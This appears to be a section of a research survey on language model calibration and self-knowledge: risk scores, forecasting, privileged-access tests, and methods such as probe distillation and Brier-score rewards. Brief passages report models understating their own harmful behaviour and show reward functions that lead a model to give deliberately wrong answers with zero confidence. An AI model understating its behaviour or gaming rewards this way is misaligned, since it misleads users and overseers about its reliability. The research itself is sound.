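Most tests of calibration use questions with one right answer, so a model that knew everything would never be unsure. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, used a task where even a perfect forecaster would be unsure. They gave models ten facts about an American from 2018 census data and asked whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. People with the same ten characteristics can have different incomes, so the correct probability is the share of them who earn more than $50,000. Models may have read about incomes in general, but nobody has written down that share for each combination of age, job and birthplace.

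Each model chose between two lettered answers, and Cruz and colleagues averaged its probabilities over both orders of the options. The table shows results for some of the 17 models, with calibration errors in percentage points.

| Model | AUROC, base | Calibration error, base | AUROC, post-trained | Calibration error, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.86 | 20 | 0.86 | 27 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.85 | 17 | 0.85 | 21 |
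| Llama 3 8B | 0.81 | 25 | 0.85 | 32 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.62 | 14 | 0.73 | 63 |

The larger models ranked people by income nearly as well as a conventional statistical model trained on 1.5 million census records, which had an AUROC of 0.90. But that model had almost no calibration error, while the base models' errors ranged from 14 to 25 points. Base models are better calibrated on MMLU's exam questions. This fits the argument from training loss, since text like exam questions is more common in the training data.

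The base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 70B discriminated equally well, but the base model was underconfident by 7 points on average and the post-trained one was overconfident by 22. In general, base models kept their probabilities in a narrow band around 50%. Post-training hardly changed the order of these probabilities but often moved them close to 0% or 100%.

Calibration error alone would be misleading here. The base version of Gemma 2B had the lowest error of any language model in the study, but also the lowest AUROC. About 37% of the people earned more than $50,000, so a model that answered 50% for everyone would have an error of only 13 points, and Gemma 2B came close to doing that.

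Both the base and post-trained versions of Mixtral 8x7B were less confident when Cruz and colleagues gave them only a person's race and place of birth than when they had all ten facts about the person. Lower confidence is appropriate with less evidence, and it's hard to explain as copying people's hedges, since the prompts contained none.

Asking for a number instead of a letter improved calibration for most post-trained models, although it usually made discrimination slightly worse. The calibration error of GPT-4o mini, for example, fell from 24 to 5 points. The effect on base models was not consistent. Mixtral 8x7B's error fell from 17 to 7 points, while Llama 3 70B's rose from 20 to 27.

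*Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) reports a similar split when language models infer voters' ethnic groups from their names. In Florida, the token probabilities of GPT-4o, a post-trained model, were overconfident, with a calibration error of 16 points compared with 10 for a standard method based on census tables. Yet language models ranked group members ahead of non-members at least as well as that method. A simple classifier trained only on a language model's labels had a calibration error of 3 points. The model's answers thus contained most of the information needed for calibrated probabilities, even though its token probabilities were too extreme.

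### Events after the training cutoff

Neither a model nor the people who wrote its training text could have read the result of an event that happened after that text ends. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested five post-trained models on 300 questions from Kalshi, a US market where people bet on future events. All the questions were settled after 1 October 2025, the latest training cutoff among the models. Each model answered yes or no and then stated, from 0 to 100, how confident it was that the answer was yes.

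Claude Opus 4.5 was the best calibrated, with an error of 12 points. Events it rated as more likely generally happened more often, but its estimates were too extreme. Events it rated below 10% happened 19% of the time, and events it rated above 90% happened 70% of the time. Its Brier score was 0.227. Since 40% of the events happened, giving 40% to every question would have scored 0.24, so Claude's estimates were only slightly more useful than the overall rate.

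Nel reports calibration errors of 28 to 40 points for the other four models, but at least the highest, GPT-5.2's 39.5, looks like the result of a misunderstood scale. GPT-5.2 gave a figure below 50% only once in 300 questions, although it must have often answered "no" to be right 65% of the time. It was evidently giving its confidence in its own answer rather than the probability of "yes". Read this way, its average confidence was 80% and its accuracy 65%, so it was overconfident by about 15 points. The result therefore gives little support to Nel's conclusion that extended reasoning makes calibration worse.

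A model can't have copied the answers to questions about events that happened after its training data ends, but it could still have picked up human forecasting habits. People publish odds on elections and matches in advance, and a model could learn from those odds how often favourites win. Prediction markets where the crowd is undecided are a harder test, because there is no clear opinion to copy.

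*Do Your Own Research* (2026) ran such a test, using rewards to further train a post-trained Qwen3.5 model on about 2,100 prediction-market questions while letting it search for evidence. The model's calibration error fell from 18.5 to 12.8 points, and it slightly outperformed Claude Opus 4.5 overall. Its advantage was greatest on 104 questions where the market price implied a probability between 30% and 70%. The model had evidently learned to do more than repeat a confident crowd, though it may have found other people's opinions in its searches.

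The improvement can also carry over to material unlike the training questions. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 reasoning models on forecasting questions generated from the news and tested them on events from May to August 2025. Calibration improved on those events and on popular benchmarks unrelated to forecasting. The models' level of confidence came from how events turned out, so human writers could not have supplied it.

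A model can become better calibrated on future events without getting better at forecasting individual ones. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewards based only on outcomes may, in some setups, teach a model to fall back on base rates.

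## Does the model know about itself, or only how hard the question is?

A model that rated questions only by their general difficulty would usually be right about its own chances of answering them correctly, even if it had learned nothing about itself.

To test for self-knowledge, researchers compare the model with an equally able outsider, usually another model. They give both the same record of which questions the first model answered correctly, then have them predict its results on new questions. If the first model predicts better, it must have information that the record doesn't contain. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses the term "privileged access hypothesis" for the claim that models have such information.

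### Two base models with different training text

Kadavath and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind with two 12-billion-parameter base models that had the same architecture. They trained model A on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset, and model B on one copy of that dataset mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. They then trained each model further on its own trivia results to produce P(IK), its predicted chance of answering a question correctly.

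A and B got many of the same questions right, so the researchers looked at the test questions that only one of them answered correctly. There were 650 that only A got right and 826 that only B got right.

| | Questions only A got right | Questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
| Model A's average P(IK) | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Model B's average P(IK) | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each model's average confidence was about 0.06 higher on the questions it answered correctly than on those the other model answered correctly. General difficulty alone can't explain this, because both models would then be more confident on the same set of questions. A shared human sense of which trivia is obscure can't explain it either, although each model's confidence might still reflect how well its own training text covered a subject.

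However, the pattern might come from the training record. Model A could have learned from its own results that it does well on literature and badly on sport, and another model trained on that record could learn the same. Kadavath and colleagues therefore trained each base model separately on each record, which gave four predictors.

| Base model used as the predictor | AUROC, predicting A's results | AUROC, predicting B's results |
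|---|---|---|
| A | 0.863 | 0.846 |
| B | 0.863 | 0.872 |

The choice of base model made no difference when predicting A's results, but starting from B was better by 0.026 when predicting B's. This could mean that only B had private information. The same numbers would also result if B were better at predicting both models by about 0.013 and each model had an advantage of about 0.013 in predicting itself, because these effects would cancel out for A and add up for B. Two models are too few to distinguish these explanations, but the advantage is small in either case.

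### Outsiders that predict as well

Later researchers found other models that judged a model's answers at least as well as the model itself did. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 and Mistral models on about 20,000 graded answers to judge whether an answer was right. Mistral 7B was better than Llama 2 7B at telling Llama's right answers from its wrong ones. But Mistral is generally the stronger model and was given the answers it was judging, so it may have done better because it had learned more of the facts.

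Kapoor and colleagues also looked at what such training teaches. A model may learn only which kinds of questions tend to produce errors. They compare this to someone who speaks only English predicting the mistakes of a friend who dabbles in many languages, by recognizing each language and checking how often the friend gets it wrong. To test for this shortcut, they replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones but kept the original labels, so that only the questions were informative. Post-trained models that learned from this data predicted correctness about as well as a probe on the original activations, but much worse than models trained on the real answers. The models therefore learn partly which questions tend to produce errors and partly how to judge an answer, and an outsider can learn both.

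*Generalized Correctness Models* tested how well post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B predicted their own and each other's results on MMLU's exam questions. When the models could see the answers, Qwen predicted both models' results better than Llama did, presumably because it knew more of the answers. When they saw only the questions, Qwen's advantage disappeared, and neither model predicted its own results better than the other did. Llama's predictions of whether it could answer were right 77.6% of the time, compared with 78.2% for Qwen's.

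This tie is weaker evidence than it seems. Llama answered 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been right about as often as either model. By that measure, neither model showed it could identify the questions Llama would get wrong, and any advantage from private self-knowledge would have had little chance to appear.

The same researchers trained one Qwen3 8B model on the records of eight models, including its own. It predicted Qwen3 8B's results with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a Qwen3 8B trained only on its own record. It also did slightly better on a model whose record was not in its training data than a predictor trained on that model's record. Removing the names of the models it was judging barely changed its AUROC in one version of the test. These results show that many of the same questions are hard for different models, so one model's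 record helps predict another's results. They don't rule out private information, because the predictor trained on eight records also had about eight times as many training examples.

### Why agreement between models hides self-knowledge

If models mostly succeed on the same questions, one model can predict another's successes well by predicting its own. Suppose two models answer 1,000 questions. Both are right on 500, both are wrong on 300, and each alone is right on another 100. The second model can predict perfectly which questions it will get right, but it has no information about the first. If it uses its predictions about itself as predictions about the first model, 800 of the 1,000 will be correct, with an AUROC of 0.79.

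A probe on the first model's activations might do no better than the outsider. This tie would look like evidence against self-knowledge, even though the outsider did well only because it had so much self-knowledge.

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) uses a test designed to avoid this problem. It covers post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, with three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. For each model, the researchers trained probes on the same correctness labels to predict whether its answers were correct. Some probes used the model's own activations at the end of the question, and others used the other models' activations at the same point.

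On the full test sets, the best outside probe usually predicted about as well as the model's own probe. Gemma's own probe had a small advantage on factual questions, but Gemma's activations were also often the best outside source for predicting the other models, so Gemma may just represent questions better in general.

Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on the questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On facts, each model's own activations now gave better predictions than the best other model's, in all nine combinations of model and question set. On mathematics, the model's own activations had no advantage.

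The advantage on facts was small. With the larger Qwen3 32B added as another possible outsider, it averaged 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC across layers and was statistically significant in seven of the nine cases. These figures imply that the models' own probes scored only about 0.50 to 0.57 on the questions where models disagreed, compared with roughly 0.7 to 0.8 on the full factual sets. Most of what a probe usually detects is therefore not specific to the model.

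Testing on questions where the models disagree also puts the outside model at a disadvantage. In the invented example, if the second model's activations perfectly predicted its own success, they would give the wrong prediction for the first model on all 200 of these questions. Some of the measured advantage may come from outside probes being misled in this way. But this can happen only if the outside model's activations contain information about its own success, which a shared scale of difficulty wouldn't provide.

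The contrast between facts and mathematics makes sense because whether a model has stored an obscure fact depends partly on chance during training, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends more on its structure, which is available to every model. The advantage on facts was near zero in the early layers and grew in later ones, as we would expect if it came from the model retrieving stored facts. The result for mathematics rests mainly on one large set of problems, because the other set yielded only 142 to 216 disagreements per pair of models.

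Agreement is even greater for whole subjects than for single questions. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, estimated how much of the variation in a model's results is specific to that model. Their formula is

1 − (r/c)²,

where r is the correlation between the model's results and the average results of other models, and c is the highest correlation that the noise in the measurements allows. If r equals c, the other models' average accounts for all the variation that can be measured reliably.

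Only about 4% of the variation in post-trained models' accuracy across subjects was specific to the individual model, so there was almost nothing for a model to know about itself that wasn't also true of other models. Failing to find self-knowledge there is therefore only weak evidence that models lack it.

### Twenty models and one scale of difficulty

Probes can find information that a model doesn't put into words. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, instead studied what models say about themselves. They asked 20 post-trained models from seven developers whether they could answer each question in six benchmarks, and recorded a yes or no. The models included versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini.

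Two models can rank the questions identically and still give different yes-or-no answers, because one has a lower cutoff for answering "yes". Moran and Whiting therefore assumed that each answer depended on whether a hidden rating on a continuous scale passed that model's cutoff, and estimated how closely the hidden ratings were related.

On factual tasks, a single shared scale accounted for much of the variation. It explained about 55% on general knowledge questions made by removing the passages from a reading comprehension test. The models differed mainly in their threshold for answering "yes" rather than "no".

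Moran and Whiting then asked whether the remaining differences were informative, that is, whether a model that predicts it can answer a question is more likely to be right than one that predicts it can't. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 0 if there is no relationship and 1 if the relationship is perfect. On the general knowledge questions, tau averaged 0.037.

Even this weak relationship disappeared among models of similar overall accuracy. A strong model that answers "yes" to nearly everything will often be right where a weaker model that answers "yes" less often is wrong. That produces a positive tau even if neither model has any information about the particular question.

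One of the mathematics benchmarks was an apparent exception. Tau averaged 0.072 and didn't shrink when the models were equally accurate, but the relationship was concentrated in pairs where developers had trained only one model to reason. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often worked through it before answering. Their answers then reflected that attempt, which doesn't require prior knowledge of their own ability.

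The researchers repeated the confidence question 20 times for each of five models, chosen as typical for one or more of the benchmarks, and used the share of "yes" answers to predict whether the model would be right. The average answer of all the models usually predicted this better. For Claude 3 Haiku on general knowledge, the AUROC was 0.750 using all the models' answers and 0.622 using its own. Part of this advantage probably comes from averaging, which removes the quirks of individual models. The average could therefore be the better predictor even if each model had some private information about itself.

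Most of these results also depend on a single yes/no judgement. A model that was 60% sure of one answer and 95% sure of another might say "yes" to both, which would hide the difference. The results are good evidence that models' explicit judgements of this kind contain little self-knowledge, but a finer scale might have revealed more.

### Fame and knowledge of the fact

Models could share a scale of difficulty largely because famous people and places appear more often in every model's training text. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, tried to separate fame from knowledge using 200 factual questions, half about subjects with the most Wikipedia page views in a larger collection and half about those with the fewest. Eight post-trained models saw a document that gave a wrong answer, reasoned about the question, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

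Across all the questions, confidence rose with page views (r = 0.305), almost entirely because models tended to answer 5 for famous subjects and 3 for obscure ones. Within the obscure group, page views had no relationship with confidence (r = −0.005). But models were slightly more confident on questions they had answered correctly before seeing the document (r = 0.134), so knowledge of the particular fact explained about 2% of the variation in confidence (0.134²).

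Jeripity Venkata, unlike Moran and Whiting, takes this as evidence of a modest signal specific to each model. The result does show that confidence responds to something besides fame, but the analysis doesn't compare one model's confidence with another model's success on the same question. Some facts about an obscure footballer are easier than others for every model, such as his nationality when his name suggests it, and the 2% might reflect only that.

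One version of the prompt also included the model's earlier answer, so the ratings may partly reflect how convincing that answer looked. On the other hand, the five-point scale probably hid some differences, since 91% of Gemini's responses were 5.

Over both groups of questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence was about as closely related to whether it had known the fact (0.387) as to fame (0.384). GPT-4o's confidence was more closely related to fame (0.312) than to whether it had known the fact (0.211).

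### Models that predict their own behaviour

The best-known evidence for privileged access comes from a different task, in which models predict properties of their own answers. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) took post-trained models and trained them to do this. For example, a model had to give the second letter of the answer it would produce if asked to continue a list of animals, without writing out the answer first. The researchers trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour, then tested both on new types of prompt.

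| Model whose behaviour they predicted | Accuracy, predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Because each model was better at predicting itself, greater general ability can't explain the results. More training examples didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's predictions of Llama hardly improved after the first 10,000.

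The models had also learned something about their own probabilities. If a model answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict a 70% chance that the second letter of its answer will be "a". On the animal task, Llama's estimates of its own probabilities were off by an average of 8.7 points after training, compared with 21.3 for the outside model. The training examples had included only Llama's most likely answer each time, so they contained no information about how likely that answer was.

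In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of these examples involved predicting its own behaviour, but the model's predictions about itself still matched its new behaviour more often than its old behaviour (35.4% versus 21.7%).

"Looking Inward" suggests that the model simulates the start of its answer and then reads off the property it was asked to predict. This would explain why the models failed to predict the length of a response or the main character of a story, which depend on text too long to simulate in one step. The models also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether they would give in when a user questioned their answer. Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time.

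In Nakkiran and colleagues' theory of calibration, a model must be able to predict its own answers but need not know whether they are right. Binder and colleagues treat P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, as related but separate, because whether an answer is correct also depends on a fact about the world. They describe Kadavath and colleagues' two-model results as mixed but generally positive.

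### Objections and later results

The main objection is that a model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, so an outsider with different training data may predict it badly even if the model can't observe itself. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) controlled for this similarity in tests of 21 open models, both base and post-trained, including versions of OLMo 2 that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

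The researchers measured each model's preference between two sentences by comparing the probabilities it assigned to them and, separately, by asking it which was better English. If a model could observe its own probabilities, its answers should match them more closely than they match the probabilities of a near-identical model.

A model's answers followed another model's probabilities more closely when the two models were more alike, but they followed its own probabilities no more closely than that similarity would predict. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, gave the same result, even with strings of random words, which have no right answer that could make the models agree.

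Song and colleagues did not train the models in self-prediction, and the models tested by Binder and colleagues were also poor at it before training, so the two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. The dispute is about what the training does. It may teach a model to use information it already had about itself, or the advantage after training may reflect similarity, which Binder and colleagues did not measure.

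Later evidence is divided. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports training post-trained versions of Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers and each other's, and finds no advantage for self-prediction. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) finds that models are no better at judging the temperature used to generate their own text than at judging it for other models' text.

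However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that a model's explanations of its own behaviour are more useful for predicting that behaviour than explanations from other model families, even stronger ones. Access to its own reasoning could give a model some of this advantage, but the advantage also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which don't reason before answering.

Agreement between models can't explain all the failures. Blandfort and Pawar included tests on which models behave very differently, such as whether they follow company policy in customer service. Across nine kinds of behaviour, the models' predictions about themselves had an average correlation of 0.24 with their actual behaviour, even after they had seen the exact test questions. When the researchers asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, the correlation was 0.28. Asking a model about itself mostly changed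 the direction of its errors, making it understate its harmful behaviour.

Even if a model predicts its own answers better than an outsider can, that wouldn't show that it monitors itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) treats privileged access (access to itself that an outsider lacks) and second-order computation (computation about its own processing) as separate conditions for introspection. A model that simulates the start of its answer would have privileged access, but it might only be answering as it always does, without any second-order computation.

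### Why stated judgements say little about base models' probabilities

Results about a model's stated judgements may not apply to its token probabilities. In Song and colleagues' experiment, both were accurate on questions of grammar, but the correlation between them never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) suggests that a model may judge sentences using explicit, factual knowledge that is separate from what it uses to write. A poor judgement about a sentence is therefore weak evidence about the probabilities the model would give it.

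The same may be true of confidence. Suppose two base models are equally accurate overall, but one was trained on more text about rodeo and the other on more about opera. The first may assign 90% probability to its rodeo answers and 40% to its opera answers, and the second the reverse. These probabilities follow each model's own strengths because each model computes them from what it has learned. If someone asked both models whether they could answer an obscure rodeo question, both might still output "no" because the question sounds hard. A study of those replies would find a shared scale of difficulty and miss the difference in the models' probabilities.

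So far, there is only indirect evidence on whether token probabilities follow a model's own strengths. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) compares the token probabilities of small Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with a predictor trained to judge from the question alone whether each model would answer correctly. The predictor had an average AUROC of 0.662 on the type of exam questions it was trained on, but only 0.546 on trivia, close to chance. Token probability reached 0.782 on the same trivia without training on the models' results.

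Token probability therefore contains information beyond the signs of difficulty that this predictor had learned. But some of that information may still concern difficulty that all models share, since an obscure question could lower every model's confidence. To separate this shared difficulty from what the model knows about itself, the researchers would also have had to test whether another model's token probabilities predicted the same results.

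Post-training is another reason for caution, because base models may judge themselves differently from models trained with reinforcement learning. Moran and Whiting suggest that this training may discourage self-assessment, since a reward for correct answers gives zero to both an expression of doubt and a confident mistake.

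## What does each reading imply for getting honest uncertainty from a model?

Someone who wants to know how far to trust a model's answer can read its token probabilities, ask it the same question many times, or train it to state its confidence more accurately. Which of these should work depends on where the model's confidence comes from. If it only reflects what people write, the distribution of the model's answers already contains all the available information about its confidence. If the model has its own estimate of whether it is right, training might teach it to state that estimate.

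### If confidence reflects how often people give an answer

If a model imitates people's answers, its useful information is in the probabilities it learned as a base model. We can read these probabilities directly or estimate them by sampling.

Most people use post-trained models, which are usually less well calibrated than base models. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the post-trained model answer and uses its base model to score the answer. The base model receives the question and the answer, and assigns a probability to each token of the answer, given everything before it. The confidence is the average of these probabilities. This requires no answer key, but it requires running a second model of the same size.

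The table compares this score with the average token probability from the post-trained model itself. The figures are calibration errors in percentage points.

| Post-trained model | TriviaQA, own | TriviaQA, base | Natural Questions, own | Natural Questions, base | MMLU, own | MMLU, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.3 | 3.1 | 45.3 | 24.6 | 10.7 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.1 | 11.2 | 55.6 | 31.6 | 25.7 | 3.9 |
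| OLMo 2 7B | 21.2 | 2.7 | 44.0 | 23.0 | 24.7 | 4.7 |

Another version saves compute by not running the base model. Tan, Yang and colleagues trained a linear map from the post-trained model's last-layer activations to the base model's activations for the same text, then used the base model's output layer to turn the result into probabilities. Across all three models and five sets of questions, the average calibration error was 18.6 points with the map and 16.4 with the full base model. If a linear map can recover most of the base model's calibration, post-training can't have erased it.

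Base-model scoring still left errors of 23 to 32 points on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Averaging token probabilities may be partly responsible. Suppose an answer is a two-token name, and the base model gives the first token 30% and the second 98%, because the surname is obvious given the first name. The probability of the whole name is about 29%, but the average is 64%.

A single temperature adjustment fitted with an answer key did much better on Natural Questions, with an error of 4.6 points for Llama, but it transferred poorly. When Tan, Yang and colleagues fitted it on one set of questions and applied it to another, Llama's calibration error averaged about 9 points higher than when they fitted it on the same set. The linear map's error hardly changed.

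If the imitation reading is correct, both base-model scoring and sampling should fail where writers share a mistake. Sampling more answers would only show how common the mistake is. Xi and colleagues found a failure of this kind in the post-trained Qwen3 14B. They asked multiple-choice questions with the options in four different orders. When the model chose the same wrong answer in all four orders, every confidence measure they tried averaged between 65% and 89%.

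Both methods should also fail on questions people have written nothing about, because training included no text that could correct the model's confidence. For example, the base models had errors of 14 to 25 points on incomes in census data. Sampling reveals a random guess, because the answers differ between attempts, but not a wrong rule that the model applies every time.

### If stated confidence copies a way of speaking

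If a model's confidence figures only imitate the way people talk, asking for them differently is unlikely to help much. We should either ignore the figures or change the text the model learns them from.

One test gives some support to ignoring the confidence that a base model states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, asked the base version of Qwen2.5 7B to reason, answer and state its confidence on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so many questions were hard to answer. The stated confidence had a calibration error of 53 points and an AUROC of 0.54, barely above chance. Reasoning before answering also harms the sampled confidence of base models, so it may account for part of the error.

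Changing the text means giving the model examples in which the confidence figures match its chance of being right. If the model has its own estimate of that chance, its activations are an obvious source for the figures.

### Training a model to state what a probe finds

Xi and colleagues found that their probe was much better calibrated than the confidence their models stated, and they used it to create training examples. They had a post-trained reasoning model answer each trivia question 20 times, stating its confidence each time. They then replaced each stated confidence with the probe's score and left the reasoning and answer unchanged.

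This can produce contradictions, such as "definitely true" next to a confidence of 35%. The researchers therefore used a second language model to check whether the wording still fitted the new figure, and discarded responses that failed. They then trained the base version of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining responses. The trained model states its confidence in ordinary text, so reading it doesn't require access to the model's activations.

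Xi and colleagues repeated the training with figures from other sources to see how much the source matters. These are the average results for Qwen3 14B on three sets of factual questions it had not trained on.

| Confidence figures in the training examples | Calibration error (points) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None (original post-trained model) | 54.2 | 0.715 |
| The model's own stated figures, unchanged | 52.2 | 0.723 |
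| Share of the 20 answers that agreed with this one | 23.6 | 0.753 |
| Share of the 20 answers that were right | 22.7 | 0.747 |
| Probe's score for this response | 11.3 | 0.783 |
| Probe's average score for the question | 9.9 | 0.785 |

Training on unchanged confidence figures preserved the old miscalibration, which fits the view that a model copies the confidence in its training examples. But the accuracy of the figures alone doesn't explain the other rows. Training on the share of right answers produced a worse-calibrated model than training on the probe's score, even though the share was a more accurate estimate of the model's success on the training questions.

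Xi and colleagues tested whether the probe's advantage came from how it ranked the training examples or from the figures it assigned them. Combining the probe's ranking with the figures from the share of right answers gave a calibration error of 14.5 points. The opposite combination gave 23.3, so the advantage came mainly from the ranking. They suggest that a model can learn this ranking because it depends on information already in the activations. Where the share of right answers departs from that information, the model can only memorize it question by question.

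This favours the view that the model has its own estimate, although that estimate may reflect little more than how hard the question is. The probe's average score for a question worked slightly better than its scores for individual responses, so the model seems to have learned mainly which questions it is likely to get right. The probe also learned its scale from trivia answers marked right or wrong. On a set of competition mathematics problems, it still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities were no longer calibrated.

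How the training applies the figures matters too. ConfTuner, a rival method that trains only the final confidence figure, ranked unfamiliar questions better than the probe-based method did, with an AUROC of 0.815. But it can leave readers unsure which figure to believe. When a response also mentioned a confidence figure during its reasoning, the final figure differed from it by more than 20 points in 28% of cases, compared with 0.1% for the probe-based method.

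### A failed experiment and its repair

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Jon-Paul Cacioli tried a similar approach on the post-trained version of Gemma 3 4B. Cacioli pre-registered the experiment, publishing the plan and the criteria for success before collecting the data. At the start, the model's stated confidence was near maximum for 97.7% of its trivia answers and had an AUROC of 0.554. A probe on a middle layer reached 0.837, so the activations contained much better information about which answers were correct than the stated confidence did.

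The model answered each of 2,000 training questions ten times. The number of correct answers determined the confidence figure in each question's training example, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli calls this self-consistency, but unlike sampled confidence, it requires an answer key.

As planned, Cacioli kept only the questions on which the model's most common answer was right, to avoid training it on wrong answers. Nearly all of the 1,107 remaining questions had high confidence figures, mostly 95%, so a model could fit the examples by writing "95%" every time. After training, AUROC fell to 0.509 and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the published criteria, the project should have stopped there.

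Cacioli then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions. AUROC rose to 0.774, above the 0.701 from the uncertainty in the model's first answer token. When Cacioli shuffled the figures among the questions as a control, AUROC was 0.501. The model had therefore learned more than a new format for its replies.

However, the model had learned only two levels of confidence. Of 1,000 test answers, it gave 494 a confidence of 5% and 498 a confidence of 95%. The first group was right 22.3% of the time and the second 77.1%, so the model's confidence was about 17 points too low for the first and 18 points too high for the second. Writing "22%" and "77%" instead would have removed most of the error. The training examples may explain why the model learned only two levels, because it had got all ten answers right or all ten wrong on 85% of the questions.

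The repair is promising, but the evidence for it is weak. Cacioli chose it after seeing the first result and tested it on one model with one training run, and the model still lost 7.5 points of accuracy. On MMLU, which was not in the training examples, AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. The clearest lesson is that a model can't learn when to express uncertainty if nearly all its training examples express high confidence.

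### Why a scoring rule rewards the right figure

Reinforcement learning can train a model to state its confidence without anyone writing the figures for it. The model gives an answer and a confidence figure, a program checks the answer, and the reward depends on the figure and whether the answer is right. The average reward must be highest when the figure equals the model's actual chance of being right.

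The Brier score has this property. Let q be the chance that the answer is right and p the confidence the model states. The penalty is (1 − p)² if the answer is right and p² if it is wrong, so the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term depends on p, and it is zero when p = q. Any other value of p raises the expected penalty by the square of its distance from q. If the chance is 60%, the expected penalty is 0.24 for stating 60% and 0.33 for stating 90%.

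Some penalties that look just as reasonable don't encourage honest confidence. Suppose the penalty were the distance from the outcome, 1 − p for a right answer and p for a wrong one. The expected penalty would be q + p(1 − 2q), which falls as p rises whenever q is above 50%. A model with a 60% chance of being right would do best by stating 100%.

Any particular answer is either right or wrong, so the chance q is the success rate among answers that the model can't tell apart. A model that can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones gets its best Brier score by always stating its average accuracy. The Brier score rewards a model for reporting what it can tell about its answers, but it can't supply information the model lacks.

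### Rewards that encourage wrong answers

The remaining term, q(1 − q), is zero both when the answer is certain to be right and when it is certain to be wrong. A model that chooses its own answer and is rewarded only for a low Brier score can therefore get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence.

Damani and colleagues avoid this by adding 1 to the reward for a right answer. The expected reward becomes

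q − (p − q)² − q(1 − q) = q² − (p − q)².

The expected reward is still highest when the stated probability p equals q, the chance of being right. The reward is then q², which rises with q, so the model gains from both a better answer and an accurate probability.

If the Brier score counts double, the expected reward for an accurate figure is q(2q − 1), which is negative when q is below 50%. On these hard questions, the model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, for a reward of zero. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, showed that this happens in practice. They trained the post-trained Qwen2.5 3B with different rewards on their own version of HotpotQA with paragraphs missing. The table shows the model's accuracy after training with each reward.

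| Reward | Easy questions | Medium questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Right answer and Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Right answer and double Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Right answer and log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the faulty rewards, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. This withholds answers, some of which would have been right, but it isn't dishonest.

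Tan, Lin and colleagues also compared several rewards that are all highest at the correct figure and don't encourage wrong answers. These rewards differ in how heavily they penalize overconfidence and underconfidence, and the trained models mostly leaned towards the error with the lighter penalty. The derivation describes the best possible policy, which real training doesn't reach.

*Rewarding Doubt* (2025) prevents deliberate errors in another way. It trains a model to state its confidence in an answer it has already given, so the model can't raise its reward by choosing a worse answer. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the combined reward for answers and confidence, but also uses the model's stated confidence in its reasoning.

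### How well these rewards work

Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA, using either a reward for right answers alone or the combined reward. They then tested the models on HotpotQA and six other question sets.

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere | AUROC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
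| Base | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 | 0.54 |
| Right answer only | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 | 0.50 |
| Right answer and Brier score | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 | 0.68 |

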